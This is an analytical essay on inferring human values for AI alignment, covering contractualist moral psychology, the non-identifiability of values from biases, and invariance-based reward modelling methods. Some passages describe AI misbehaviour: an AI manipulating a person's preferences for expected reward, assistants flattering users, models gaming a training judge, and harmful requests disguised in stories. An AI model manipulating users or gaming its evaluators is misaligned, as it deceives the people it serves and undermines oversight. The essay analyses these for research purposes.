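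Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued in 2007 that ideas from grammar are of limited use in explaining moral judgement. They questioned whether moral judgement has the layered structure of a sentence, and whether moral diversity comes from a few adjustable settings, as some linguists believe the diversity of languages does. Other critics doubt that the rules are innate. Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed in 2016 that children could learn from a few examples whether a rule covers only what people do or also what they allow to happen. If the broader rule covers twice as many possible violations, three examples that all involve doing something are eight (2³) times as likely under the narrower rule.

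Barrett and colleagues found that societies differ widely in how much intention matters to moral judgement, which is a further difficulty for Mikhail's account. His defenders can reply that societies adjust the rules differently, but then people share the categories they use to describe acts and perhaps not the rules. Shared categories would still help a designer, who would know to record what the agent intended and what was a side effect. A model cannot recover either from the number of deaths.

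### What the people in the queue would agree to

Contractualism is the view that morality consists of terms that people could agree on for their mutual benefit. Sydney Levine, Fiery Cushman and two colleagues have turned it into a theory of how people think, which they call resource-rational contractualism. On this theory, people sometimes allow someone to break a rule because those affected would agree to it. *When rules are over-ruled* (2024) describes virtual bargaining, in which a person works out whether they would agree by imagining the negotiation. Another way to work this out is universalisation, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

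An invented example shows how one process can give different verdicts. Five people are queuing at a deli when a sixth drops his soup spoon. Going straight to the counter for a new one is worth 10 to him, and each of the others loses 1. In this single case the five have no reason to agree. But if all six eat there regularly and are equally likely to drop a spoon, each expects to gain (10 − 5)/6, or about 0.83, per dropped spoon from a policy of letting people skip the queue. If skipping the queue for a soda is worth only 4, each expects to lose about 0.17 per soda from a policy that allows it, and they will refuse. In a busier town, where each person loses 3 from every interruption, they would refuse the spoon as well.

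Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected judgements about such cases in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people with different reasons for skipping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. There were 25 reasons across the three locations. Participants said whether the person in each scenario could skip the queue. They also rated how skipping would affect that person, various people in the queue, and everyone if all those in the same situation skipped. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a version of the study with a fourth location and 403 participants. According to that paper, the scenarios varied the delay, how badly off the person would be if they had to wait, and whether skipping violated the function of the queue.

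Approval varied gradually from one reason to the next, and no simple rule, such as letting people skip if they don't want the main service, accounted for the pattern. The rating about everyone skipping correlated most strongly with the verdict. The benefit to the person skipping had no detectable effect on verdicts, which is odd if people are imagining a bargain, since the others would weigh that benefit against their own delay. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the other two places, but so did the reasons for skipping, so the location may not be responsible.

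Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated the consequences of an action instead of asking people to rate them. Forty-nine participants watched clips of a video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to go straight for it. They rated how acceptable the character's action was, from −50 to 50. The 39 maps differed in their obstacles and number of wells. For each map, the researchers simulated what would happen if all eight characters took the shortest path to water, and used the change in total time as a measure of universalisability. They also measured how the single character's action changed the total time, the order in which the others finished, how long the others were delayed, and the gap between the first and last to finish.

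In one map, two characters at a time can walk down a narrow path to a well. A third slips in behind them out of turn. This slightly improves the total time and harms the others very little, but people judged it wrong. One explanation from the simulation is that the characters would block the path if everyone did this.

A linear model with all five measures predicted the average judgement of each map with a correlation of 0.89 (explaining 79 per cent of the variation between maps), compared with 0.84 (70 per cent) for a model without universalisability. The full model also did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters (314 against 326, where lower is better). Leaving out the places that others lost in the finishing order lowered the correlation slightly more, to 0.83. Universalisation therefore seems to be one influence among several.

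The fit is good, but the researchers estimated six numbers from 39 averages and measured the fit on the same maps. The individual coefficients are also hard to interpret, because the measures overlap. Taken literally, they imply that people approved more of leaving the queue the more doing so widened the gap between first and last. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to each participant separately, universalisability was a significant predictor for 64 per cent of them. Some of the others may have used it too weakly to detect in 39 answers, but the process may also differ between people. All but one of the participants who made moral judgements had grown up in the United States.

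Chater and Zeitoun found broader support in five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 people, in which agreement and consent affected moral decisions and judgements. Critics doubt that bargaining explains enough. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two outcomes that rational bargainers would reach. Over 80 per cent thought one of them immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points to moral judgements about beings that cannot take part in a bargain, and argues that theories based on rules or outcomes explain more than the contractualists allow.

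### Using imagined agreement to guide an AI system

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach. One way they suggest to define the best agreement is the economist John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement $x$ with the largest product of gains,

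$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x),$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with no agreement. If one arrangement gives two people 4 each and another gives them 9 and 1, the products are 16 and 9, so the first wins although its total is smaller. (Nobody may lose, since two losses would also multiply to a positive number.)

Finding the best arrangement may take too much time or information, so the system would choose among less demanding methods. It could bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted alike, or apply a rule that people agreed on earlier. It should pick the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the time and information the method needs. Suppose a rule with no penalty leads to the arrangement worth 9 and simulated bargaining leads to the one worth 16. Bargaining is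 the better choice if its penalty is 5, but not if it is 8.

A problem with this formula is that whether bargaining is worthwhile depends on the units used to measure gains. Measuring one person's gains on a scale ten times as fine doesn't change which arrangement has the largest product, but it turns 9 and 16 into 90 and 160, and bargaining is then worthwhile even at a cost of 8. Someone therefore has to choose a scale for each person's gains. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option, and accept that other standards, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject, could replace mutual benefit.

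They classify training on human comparisons as the use of precedent, in which a system looks for the already judged case most like the new one. A reward model would then hold the results of past bargains without the reasoning behind them, which may be why it fails when circumstances change. A system that simulated the bargaining could adjust to a busier deli, but it would need to know how much each person gains or loses. If it inferred this from choices that depend on wording, its estimates would depend on wording too, which is the original problem.

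### Rankings that hold under every frame

Economists face this difficulty when they want to say which policy makes people better off. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on those rankings that a person's choices never contradict. Let $C(S,f)$ be the options she is willing to choose from the set $S$ under the frame $f$. Then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

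$$y \notin C(S,f) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ containing both } x \text{ and } y, \text{ and every } f.$$

That is, she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

Such rankings can't be circular. If $x\,P^*\,y$, $y\,P^*\,z$ and $z\,P^*\,x$, she couldn't choose anything from $\{x,y,z\}$, because each option would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel therefore get a usable ranking from inconsistent choices without a theory of what caused the inconsistency.

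The relation works like an invariance constraint on one person's verdicts, and discards reasons in the same way. It can't rank the two programmes in the disease problem for anyone whose choice changes with the wording. It also can't rank taking an apple against taking nothing for Sen's polite guest, who had a good reason to choose differently from the two bowls. It would still place both disease programmes above one that saved nobody, if people never chose that one. Applying it also requires each person to choose under several frames, because an annotator who has seen only one wording will appear to have unambiguous preferences.

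Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to rank more options by leaving out choices that a person made while misunderstanding the facts. Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without any errors of attention, memory or self-control. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this practice treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have offered no evidence that the inner agent exists.

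For example, suppose someone takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily reveal which one she really prefers. She may know everything about both and feel more like eating whichever is in front of her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. That seems right when there is an identifiable mistake, such as thinking that the cake contains no nuts, but it doesn't help when someone has made no mistake and still responds to the cake's position. The critique is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic relation, which refers only to choices, than against attempts to fill its gaps.

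### Why choices cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can fill these gaps by itself. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says how much she values each outcome, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. If $\pi$ is what she would do in every possible situation, then any pair with

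$$p(R) = \pi$$

explains her behaviour perfectly. For every reward function there is such a planner, namely one that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The proof assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so collecting more data can't help.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that choosing the simplest explanation fails. One explanation is that she values nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Both add only a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour.

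Favouring simpler explanations doesn't even settle whether she wants something or its opposite. If $(p,R)$ fits, so does a pair in which her values are reversed and she reliably does what is worst by her own standards. Reversing both signs barely lengthens the program. These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations take little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Since people disagree about what is rational, their behaviour doesn't determine those details.

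The disease problem shows how the result affects a reward model. Treat the two groups' answers as coming from one person, and let her chance of choosing the certain programme under frame $f$ be

$$P(\text{certain} \mid f) = \sigma(v_f + b_f),$$

where $v_f$ is how much more she values the certain programme than the gamble, and $b_f$ is a push from the wording that has nothing to do with value. The data give $v_f + b_f$ as 0.94 under "saved" and −1.27 under "die". At least four explanations fit, apart from rounding:

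| Explanation | Value, "saved" | Value, "die" | Bias, "saved" | Bias, "die" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values depend on the frame | 0.94 | −1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Values are fixed and both frames bias equally | −0.16 | −0.16 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Values are fixed and only "die" biases | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| Values are fixed and only "saved" biases | −1.27 | −1.27 | +2.21 | 0 |

All four predict the same choices, but they lead to different advice. An assistant that accepted the first would recommend the certain programme or the gamble depending on the wording. One that accepted the third would always recommend the certain programme, and one that accepted the fourth would always recommend the gamble.

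Adding environments doesn't show whether a frame changes people's values or biases their choices. Suppose a developer collects answers to a thousand more problems about floods, fires and epidemics, each in both frames, and each frame biases people by the same amount in every problem. From the answers to problem $k$, the developer can infer only $v_{k,f} + b_f$, the sum of the value and the bias under frame $f$. Adding any amount to the values under a frame and subtracting it from that frame's bias leaves every prediction unchanged. A model in which values depend on the frame and the bias is zero therefore fits exactly as well as one in which values are fixed and the frame biases choices.

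A designer who adds an invariance constraint to make the score ignore the wording assumes that the first explanation is false. The designer also implicitly chooses among the other three. For example, a model trained equally on both groups' answers ends up nearly indifferent, which is close to the second explanation. Its designer has in effect assumed that the two frames mislead people equally in opposite directions.

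### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what people probably value or what counts as nearly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that humans must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Reward modelling already makes one such assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model has no term for bias. If the wording is among the model's inputs, it will therefore treat every effect of the wording as a value.

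Broome's rule that only a justified difference may change a preference would exclude the first explanation if the wording conveys nothing new, but it would leave open which of the other three is right. A developer could then declare one frame trustworthy, or measure the bias where the values are known. Suppose people play a game for points in which a safe option and a gamble are worth the same number. If 75 per cent choose the safe option under "saved" wording and 25 per cent under "die" wording, the bias is about 1.1 each way, which would support the second explanation. This works only if players care only about points and the wording affects them the same way in a game as in an epidemic.

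Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this approach in 2019 with simulated people whose biases the learner didn't know. The learner either saw some tasks with known rewards or assumed that people were close to rational. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a flexible planning model that was inaccurate enough to cancel the gain. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models of choice before inferences about reward go wrong. Neither project removes the need for assumptions, but both help a designer see the consequences of a wrong one.

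Looking at how a person decides, as well as what she decides, could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and staying in with a hand that very few others can beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same action, and seeing the calculation in her head would show which one she has. But this requires knowing what each part of the calculation stands for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

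Models of moral psychology can help separate factual mistakes from values when a judgement depends on a prediction. If someone condemns leaving the queue because she thinks everyone would collide if they all did it, and the simulation shows that they wouldn't, her mistake is weak evidence about her values. People's predictions in the queue game correlated at 0.84 with the simulated results, which leaves some room for such mistakes. Kwon and colleagues add that people may base their prediction partly on how well things went when one character left the queue. The simulation can be wrong too, since it ignores people's ability to anticipate one another and step aside.

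No simulation can show that someone is mistaken to care what would happen if everyone did the same. Resource-rational theories treat apparent biases as efficient uses of limited time and attention, but they may not settle such questions either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this idea for the environments in which humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to carry out, and objected that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

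### When asking changes the answer

All these methods assume that people's values stay the same while being measured. Evidence that people construct preferences as they answer already casts doubt on this, and answering can also have lasting effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. They conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention.

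A small calculation shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose someone has no preference between two responses, but choosing one gives them a half-point preference for it from then on. If the developer repeats the question later, that person will give the same answer 62 per cent of the time. Someone who had a steady one-point preference all along would do so 61 per cent of the time. From a single retest, the developer can't tell whether the first question revealed a preference or created one. More repetitions might help. If each choice adds another half point, the first person, after giving the same answer twice, will give it a third time with a probability of 73 per cent.

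An assistant that talks to someone every day has far more influence than a survey, and may also have a reason to use it. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a system that is almost sure it knows what a person values. It gives a probability of 1 per cent to an alternative, that whatever it manipulates her into wanting is what she really values there. Suppose the best it can do for her real values is worth 10. By manipulating her, it could give her a desire that is easy to satisfy and worth 100, while her real values would still do fairly well, at 9.5. The expected value of manipulation is then

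$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 = 10.4,$$

which is more than 10. Being nearly certain of the right answer doesn't protect her if the wrong one offers a large enough reward.

Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to treat a person's preferences as part of the system's changing state. In their model, the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs all change together. If $z_t$ stands for all three at step $t$, the next state is a random draw that depends on the current state and on two further influences:

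$$z_{t+1} \sim P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, m_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is what the AI system does and $m_t$ is the form of the interaction, including how the system frames options and asks questions. The preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through goals and commitments to abstract values.

They build on a similar model by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing alignment methods implicitly favour preferences from different times. Imitating people favours what they wanted before the system influenced them, while training on their feedback favours what they say afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes this test, but it may be one of the few policies that do in practice.

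Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how the system may change someone. One limits conflict between the layers of her preferences over time. Another requires that she not regret what happened when she judges it by her final preferences. Each has a loophole if used alone. A system could reduce the conflict between a woman's career and her family by making her care less about her family, and it could avoid regret by shaping the preferences she later judges by. Kanwal and Tran want further limits to guard against such manipulation, but they only sketch the problem and don't offer a tested method.

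To apply it, a developer would have to learn how people's preferences respond to particular questions, framings and habits of use. The developer could learn some of this by experiment, for example by randomly varying what an assistant asks and following its users for months. An invariance method might even help here if people's preferences change in similar ways in different places. The developer would also need to know which changes people find acceptable, and people might answer that differently before and after the change.

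## Choosing which features the constraint may cover

Every invariance constraint assumes that some feature should not affect a judgement. Depending on the method, the designer names the irrelevant features, a language model lists the relevant ones, or the training procedure separates the two.

In early methods, the way the data was divided determined which features the constraint covered. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treated each person demonstrating a task as an environment and applied the IRM penalty. They assumed that all the demonstrators were at least partly pursuing the same goal. In the same year, Rui Zheng and colleagues published group invariant learning, which automatically sorts the training data into the groups on which the assistant's performance differs most, then trains the assistant to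 do well on the hard groups. Neither method requires anyone to specify which features are irrelevant, so it is difficult to check whether the right ones were treated that way. More recent methods make the choice easier to see.

### Penalising a named feature

The causal reward model of Wang and colleagues requires the designer to name a spurious feature, such as length. It sorts responses into bins, for example under 100 words, 100 to 300 words, and over 300 words. Training then minimises

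$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting people's choices. In the second, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty uses the function, from a given family, whose average differs most between the two bins, and squares that difference. If the family contained only straight lines, the penalty would compare only average scores. With the Gaussian kernel, which Wang and colleagues give as an example, the family is much richer, and the penalty is zero only if the scores have the same distribution in both bins.

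This is the unconditional version of the penalty. The conditional version applies the same penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses. Wang and colleagues compared the two in a test of flattery, in which a user asks a question, suggests an answer and admits to being unsure. The chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." in about 80 per cent of the training pairs, and the rejected response did in the rest. They then trained an assistant with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one.

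The conditional version may have done better because it doesn't penalize a model for rewarding correctness. Suppose a model scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 and ignores the phrase. Since the chosen responses are the correct ones, responses with the phrase average 0.8 and those without it average 0.2. The unconditional penalty counts this gap against the model, even though the model does exactly what the designer wants. The conditional penalty is zero because the chosen responses all score 1 and the rejected ones all score 0, with or without the phrase.

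However, the test has a serious flaw. The user always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is always true. If an assistant stops saying this, it may have stopped flattering users, or it may have stopped telling them when they are right. To find out which, the test would also have to include users who are wrong and check that the assistant still agrees with those who are right.

For length, Wang and colleagues report that both versions outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Heavier penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less bias. But an excessive penalty would produce the same trend, and the penalty apparently was excessive in the models that scored concise wrong answers above correct ones.

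Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty is safer in general. On film reviews, the conditional penalty weakened the false link between a topic and the verdict more, but the model trained with it was less accurate than the ordinary model for all three topics tested.

Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to 60 demographic groups. They tested the resulting assistants on questions such as whether a patient of a stated age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. In the scenarios designed to reveal implicit bias, the unconditional penalty cut the measured effect of age from 0.261 to 0.036, but the effect of race only from 0.230 to 0.213. Age can be a medical reason in a decision about a transplant, while few people would defend race as a reason for priority. The penalty removed most of the effect that might sometimes be justified and hardly touched the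 other. (These figures average over many kinds of decision, so much of the effect of age may have been unjustified too.)

### Naming the context as the feature

The feedback example shows what happens if the designer names a feature that changes people's reasons. Suppose a designer wants the assistant to treat everyone alike, and puts feedback for professionals in one bin and feedback for mourners in the other. The correct scores are $x_1+2x_2$ for a professional and $x_1-x_2$ for a mourner. Both average zero, but their variances are

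$$1^2+2^2=5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1^2+1^2=2.$$

If the scores are normally distributed and the Gaussian kernel has width 1, the correct model has a squared discrepancy of about 0.04. A model that scores accuracy alone and ignores bluntness has a discrepancy of zero, so the penalty favours it over the correct model. The conditional version has the same fault. If people always choose the higher-scoring of two pieces of feedback, the chosen one scores 1.26 on average for professionals and 0.80 for mourners.

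A model can satisfy the unconditional penalty and still take bluntness into account if it multiplies every mourner's score by about 1.58. Both bins then have a variance of 5, and their distributions match. The model still ranks feedback correctly for each person, but it exaggerates how much mourners care. For a mourner, a one-point lead becomes 1.58 points, which raises the predicted chance of choosing the better comment from 73 to 83 per cent.

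Full counterfactual invariance would do more damage. The best model it allows is the pooled one, which scores a comment the same for everyone and makes the assistant blunter with mourners. If the model's input doesn't include who is asking, the penalty has no effect, because both bins contain the same mix of comments and any weights satisfy it.

### Pairs written by a language model

A designer can only name the spurious features that come to mind. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by identifying what makes an answer good instead. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list attributes such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrite existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as it can. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers teaches the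 reward model to respond to these attributes.

A second kind of pair teaches it what to ignore. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use. It labels the pair a tie, and training adds the loss

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

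No annotator chooses between the answers in either kind of pair. The improved answer is labelled better because a language model was told to improve it, and the two irrelevant answers are labelled a tie on the assumption that the differences between them no longer matter. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat the earlier methods. But two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about what makes an answer good, so this result does not show that the listed attributes are people's reasons for preferring an answer.

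This depends on an explicit assumption by Srivastava and colleagues that the relation between the question, the relevant attributes and the reward would stay the same if someone repeated the whole process with a different labeller. This is again the assumption of a shared annotator, but in a weaker form than IRM needs when the summary leaves out the context. The question is one of the inputs, so an attribute's weight may vary between questions. The paper's theoretical analysis also allows the relevant attributes to interact in pairs.

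The irrelevant questions fit this rule well. If a blunt and a gentle comment on a eulogy are both attached to a question about tax returns, the model has to score them equally. It can still score the gentle comment higher when a mourner asks about the eulogy, because the constraint removes only a bonus for bluntness that applies whatever the question is.

Crome therefore works poorly for considerations that always count. Suppose that one of two useless replies to the tax question also insults the user. Most people would prefer the other reply, but Crome would label the pair a tie. If Crisp is right that some reasons never vary, or Stangl is right that vices always count against an act, such pairs teach a model to disregard reasons that always count.

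Rewriting an answer to change only its style has a different problem, because the rewrite can change the substance too. Srivastava and colleagues, who tried treating a paraphrase as a tie with the original answer, point this out. For example, a paraphrase that drops a qualification is shorter but less accurate.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, Crome's best average accuracy was 87.8 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier method that also added artificial pairs. In all six comparisons, Crome scored 6 to 12 points higher on safety questions. It did slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of the six, though chat scores were already above 92 per cent, which left little room to improve. Still, one would expect this pattern if a language model can list the reasons for rejecting a wrong proof more reliably than the reasons for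 liking a conversation.

### When length is a legitimate reason

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model, CausalRM, that uses neither kind of list. The model turns a prompt and response into 128 "causal" numbers and 512 "non-causal" numbers, and computes the score from the causal set alone. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal set, while training alters that set to make the predictions fail. Another penalty limits how much information the causal set can carry.

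Here a feature counts as causal if it helps to predict people's choices. This is a poor standard when the choices are biased. If annotators reliably favour flattery, flattery helps to predict their choices, so it counts as causal. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal set can recover the true reasons, but they assume that environments differ only in spurious features and that the reasons determine the reward in the same way in every environment. The training procedure has no separate environments to compare, so it has to separate causal from spurious features using one set of preferences.

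In the experiments it often found a sensible one. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to most of the chosen responses in a training set. In a test where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model trained on this set was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on the original data. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Hardly anyone has a reason to care about such a phrase, so ignoring it is clearly right.

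Length is less simple. Yang and colleagues grouped the chosen solutions to maths problems, which in these data are the correct ones, into bands by length and compared the average reward in each band. The standard deviation between bands was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a reward model with the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a method that gives length a separate score. Among correct solutions, extra words usually add nothing to correctness, so a nearly constant reward is a good sign, provided the model still responds to correctness. Yang and colleagues checked this by changing a right final answer to a wrong one and leaving the rest alone. CausalRM lowered its score 86 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for an ordinary reward model.

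The same flat line would be a mistake for answers that differ in content. Suppose that a typical 100-word answer to a medical question makes two useful points, a typical 300-word answer makes four, and people care only about the points. A model that adds 1 to the reward for each useful point will score the longer answers 2 higher on average, even though it ignores length. To make the average reward constant, it would have to subtract 1 for every 100 words. An answer that made three points in 250 words would then score 1 lower than one that made the same three points in 150. Forcing the reward to be independent of length would therefore create a bias against length that people don't have.

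Opposite effects in different tasks can also cancel out in an average. If a model correctly rewards short summaries and long stories to the same degree, its average reward may not change with length at all. A designer who looked only at the average would then conclude that length had no influence, although it matters in both tasks.

Length can be a legitimate reason to prefer one answer over another, for instance when someone asks for a single sentence or has to read the answer aloud in two minutes. A patient with a new diagnosis may want a slower explanation of the same facts than a nurse would. Whether length is spurious can therefore be judged only for a particular task, with the content held fixed. It very probably is spurious for the final answer to an equation, but it can't be for a summary, because a summary as long as the original has failed.

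### Holding the reliable case fixed

Sometimes the designer is sure that a difference is irrelevant but trusts the judgements in one setting more than in another. An assistant may refuse a harmful request that is stated plainly, then help when the same request is part of a story or comes with a worthy motive. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) want the assistant to behave the same way in both cases. They write several versions of each request. Some versions, called anchors, use multiple choice or a similar format, so a simple rule can mark the answers. The others are open-ended and need a language model to judge the answers, which is less reliable.

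V-REx, which penalises unequal error, looks like a natural choice here. With one anchor and one open version, it minimises

$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2,$$

where $R_a$ and $R_o$ are the risks, meaning the average rewards with the sign reversed. Suppose the assistant earns an average reward of 2 on the anchor and 1 on the open version, and $\lambda=4$. The objective is $-1.5+1=-0.5$. If the assistant gets worse at the anchor, so that its reward there drops to 1.5, the objective becomes $-1.25+0.25=-1$. Training counts this as progress, even though the assistant has improved at nothing. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, such a harmful direction exists whenever the anchor is doing better and $\lambda$ exceeds one divided by the gap.

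Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda\,\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the anchor's current risk as a constant. The penalty can then push only the open answers towards the anchor's level. The anchor's performance may still change, because both kinds of answer come from the same network. If an open answer scores higher than the anchor, the penalty pushes its score down, on the assumption that the assistant has probably found a way to please the judge.

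The researchers added each penalty to a standard training method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. They tested the assistants on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones that a different model had written in a different way. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the assistant got every version right.

| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, familiar | Moral, new | Maths, familiar | Maths, new |
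|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

AIR raised this figure by an average of 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 on new ones across the three subjects. V-REx did the most harm in safety and moral reasoning, where the judge is least reliable, and little in maths, where a rule can mark nearly everything, which fits the explanation well. A separate, stronger language model marked the open answers in these tests, so the gains are unlikely to come only from scoring well with the judge used in training.

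AIR equalises expected reward, not verdicts. An assistant could choose "tell the truth" in the multiple-choice version and recommend a lie in the open version, and the penalty would be zero if the judge scored the second answer as highly as the rule scored the first. It could also give the same verdict twice and incur a penalty because the judge gave the open version a lower score. Whether equal reward means equal verdicts depends on how good the judge is. The table shows that consistency rose in practice, as measured by the marking model.

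Whoever groups the prompts decides which features are irrelevant. Putting two requests in one group assumes that they express the same intent and deserve equally good behaviour. This is reasonable for a harmful request with and without a made-up story. A question about the lethal dose of a drug is harder to place, since a hospital pharmacist and a person in distress may ask it in nearly the same words. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that too heavy a penalty lowered accuracy, and suggest that it may suppress cues that legitimately belong to one version of a prompt.

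### Clear-cut cases as anchors for dilemmas

The moral part of the test relies on a much stronger assumption about which cases belong together. Its anchors are scenarios with an unambiguous answer, and its open versions are dilemmas where the assistant must justify a choice under uncertainty. A dilemma is usually hard because it contains a consideration that the clear-cut case lacks. Applying the standard from the clear-cut case to the dilemma resembles the last step of a contrast argument, which Kagan criticised for assuming that a factor works the same way everywhere.

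In one published example, a scientist is applying for a grant. A source of doubtful reliability says that the project is borderline, and that emphasising the most optimistic projections, which nobody has verified, would give it a 70 per cent chance. The assistant refuses to submit "false or exaggerated projections" and promises to state the uncertainties. Wang, Yao and colleagues present this decent answer as resistance to a prompt that encourages deception. But the prompt was about emphasising unverified projections, which a scientist could do while saying plainly that they are unverified. The assistant treated a question about emphasis as a question about lying, which has an easy answer.

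The judge's marking scheme may encourage this. The judge receives the scenario, a criterion from the dataset and the assistant's answer, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the answer meets the criterion. The reward is 2.5 if the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are at least 1 (a probability of about 73 per cent or more), −1 if they are −0.5 or less (about 38 per cent or less), and −0.5 in between. An uncertain verdict is therefore penalised even if thoughtful people disagree about the dilemma. Over many rounds of training, an assistant could learn to sound certain.

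The rise from 14.7 to 47.8 per cent on new moral prompts shows that the assistant met the dataset's criteria more consistently, but not that the criteria are right for the dilemmas or that people would apply the lesson of the clear-cut cases in the same way. It would be fairer to ask people about both the clear-cut cases and the dilemmas, and to use a clear-cut case as an anchor only for dilemmas where most of them thought the same consideration applied and gave it the same weight.

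### Deciding feature by feature

All four methods can work well when the designer chooses the right feature, but the designer can't use any of them to check that choice. The designer can consider one feature at a time, starting with evidence that the feature is not a reason.

The most direct evidence of whether people care about a feature comes from showing them pairs of responses that differ in that feature and little else, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. An even split may mean that people don't care about the feature, or that half like it and half dislike it, as would happen with bluntness if half of them were mourners. To tell these apart, the designer should ask people why they chose as they did, and whether they stand by the choice after seeing both versions. For some features, such as a reader's foreign name, the case against letting them affect the learned values is moral and doesn't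 depend on which responses people choose.

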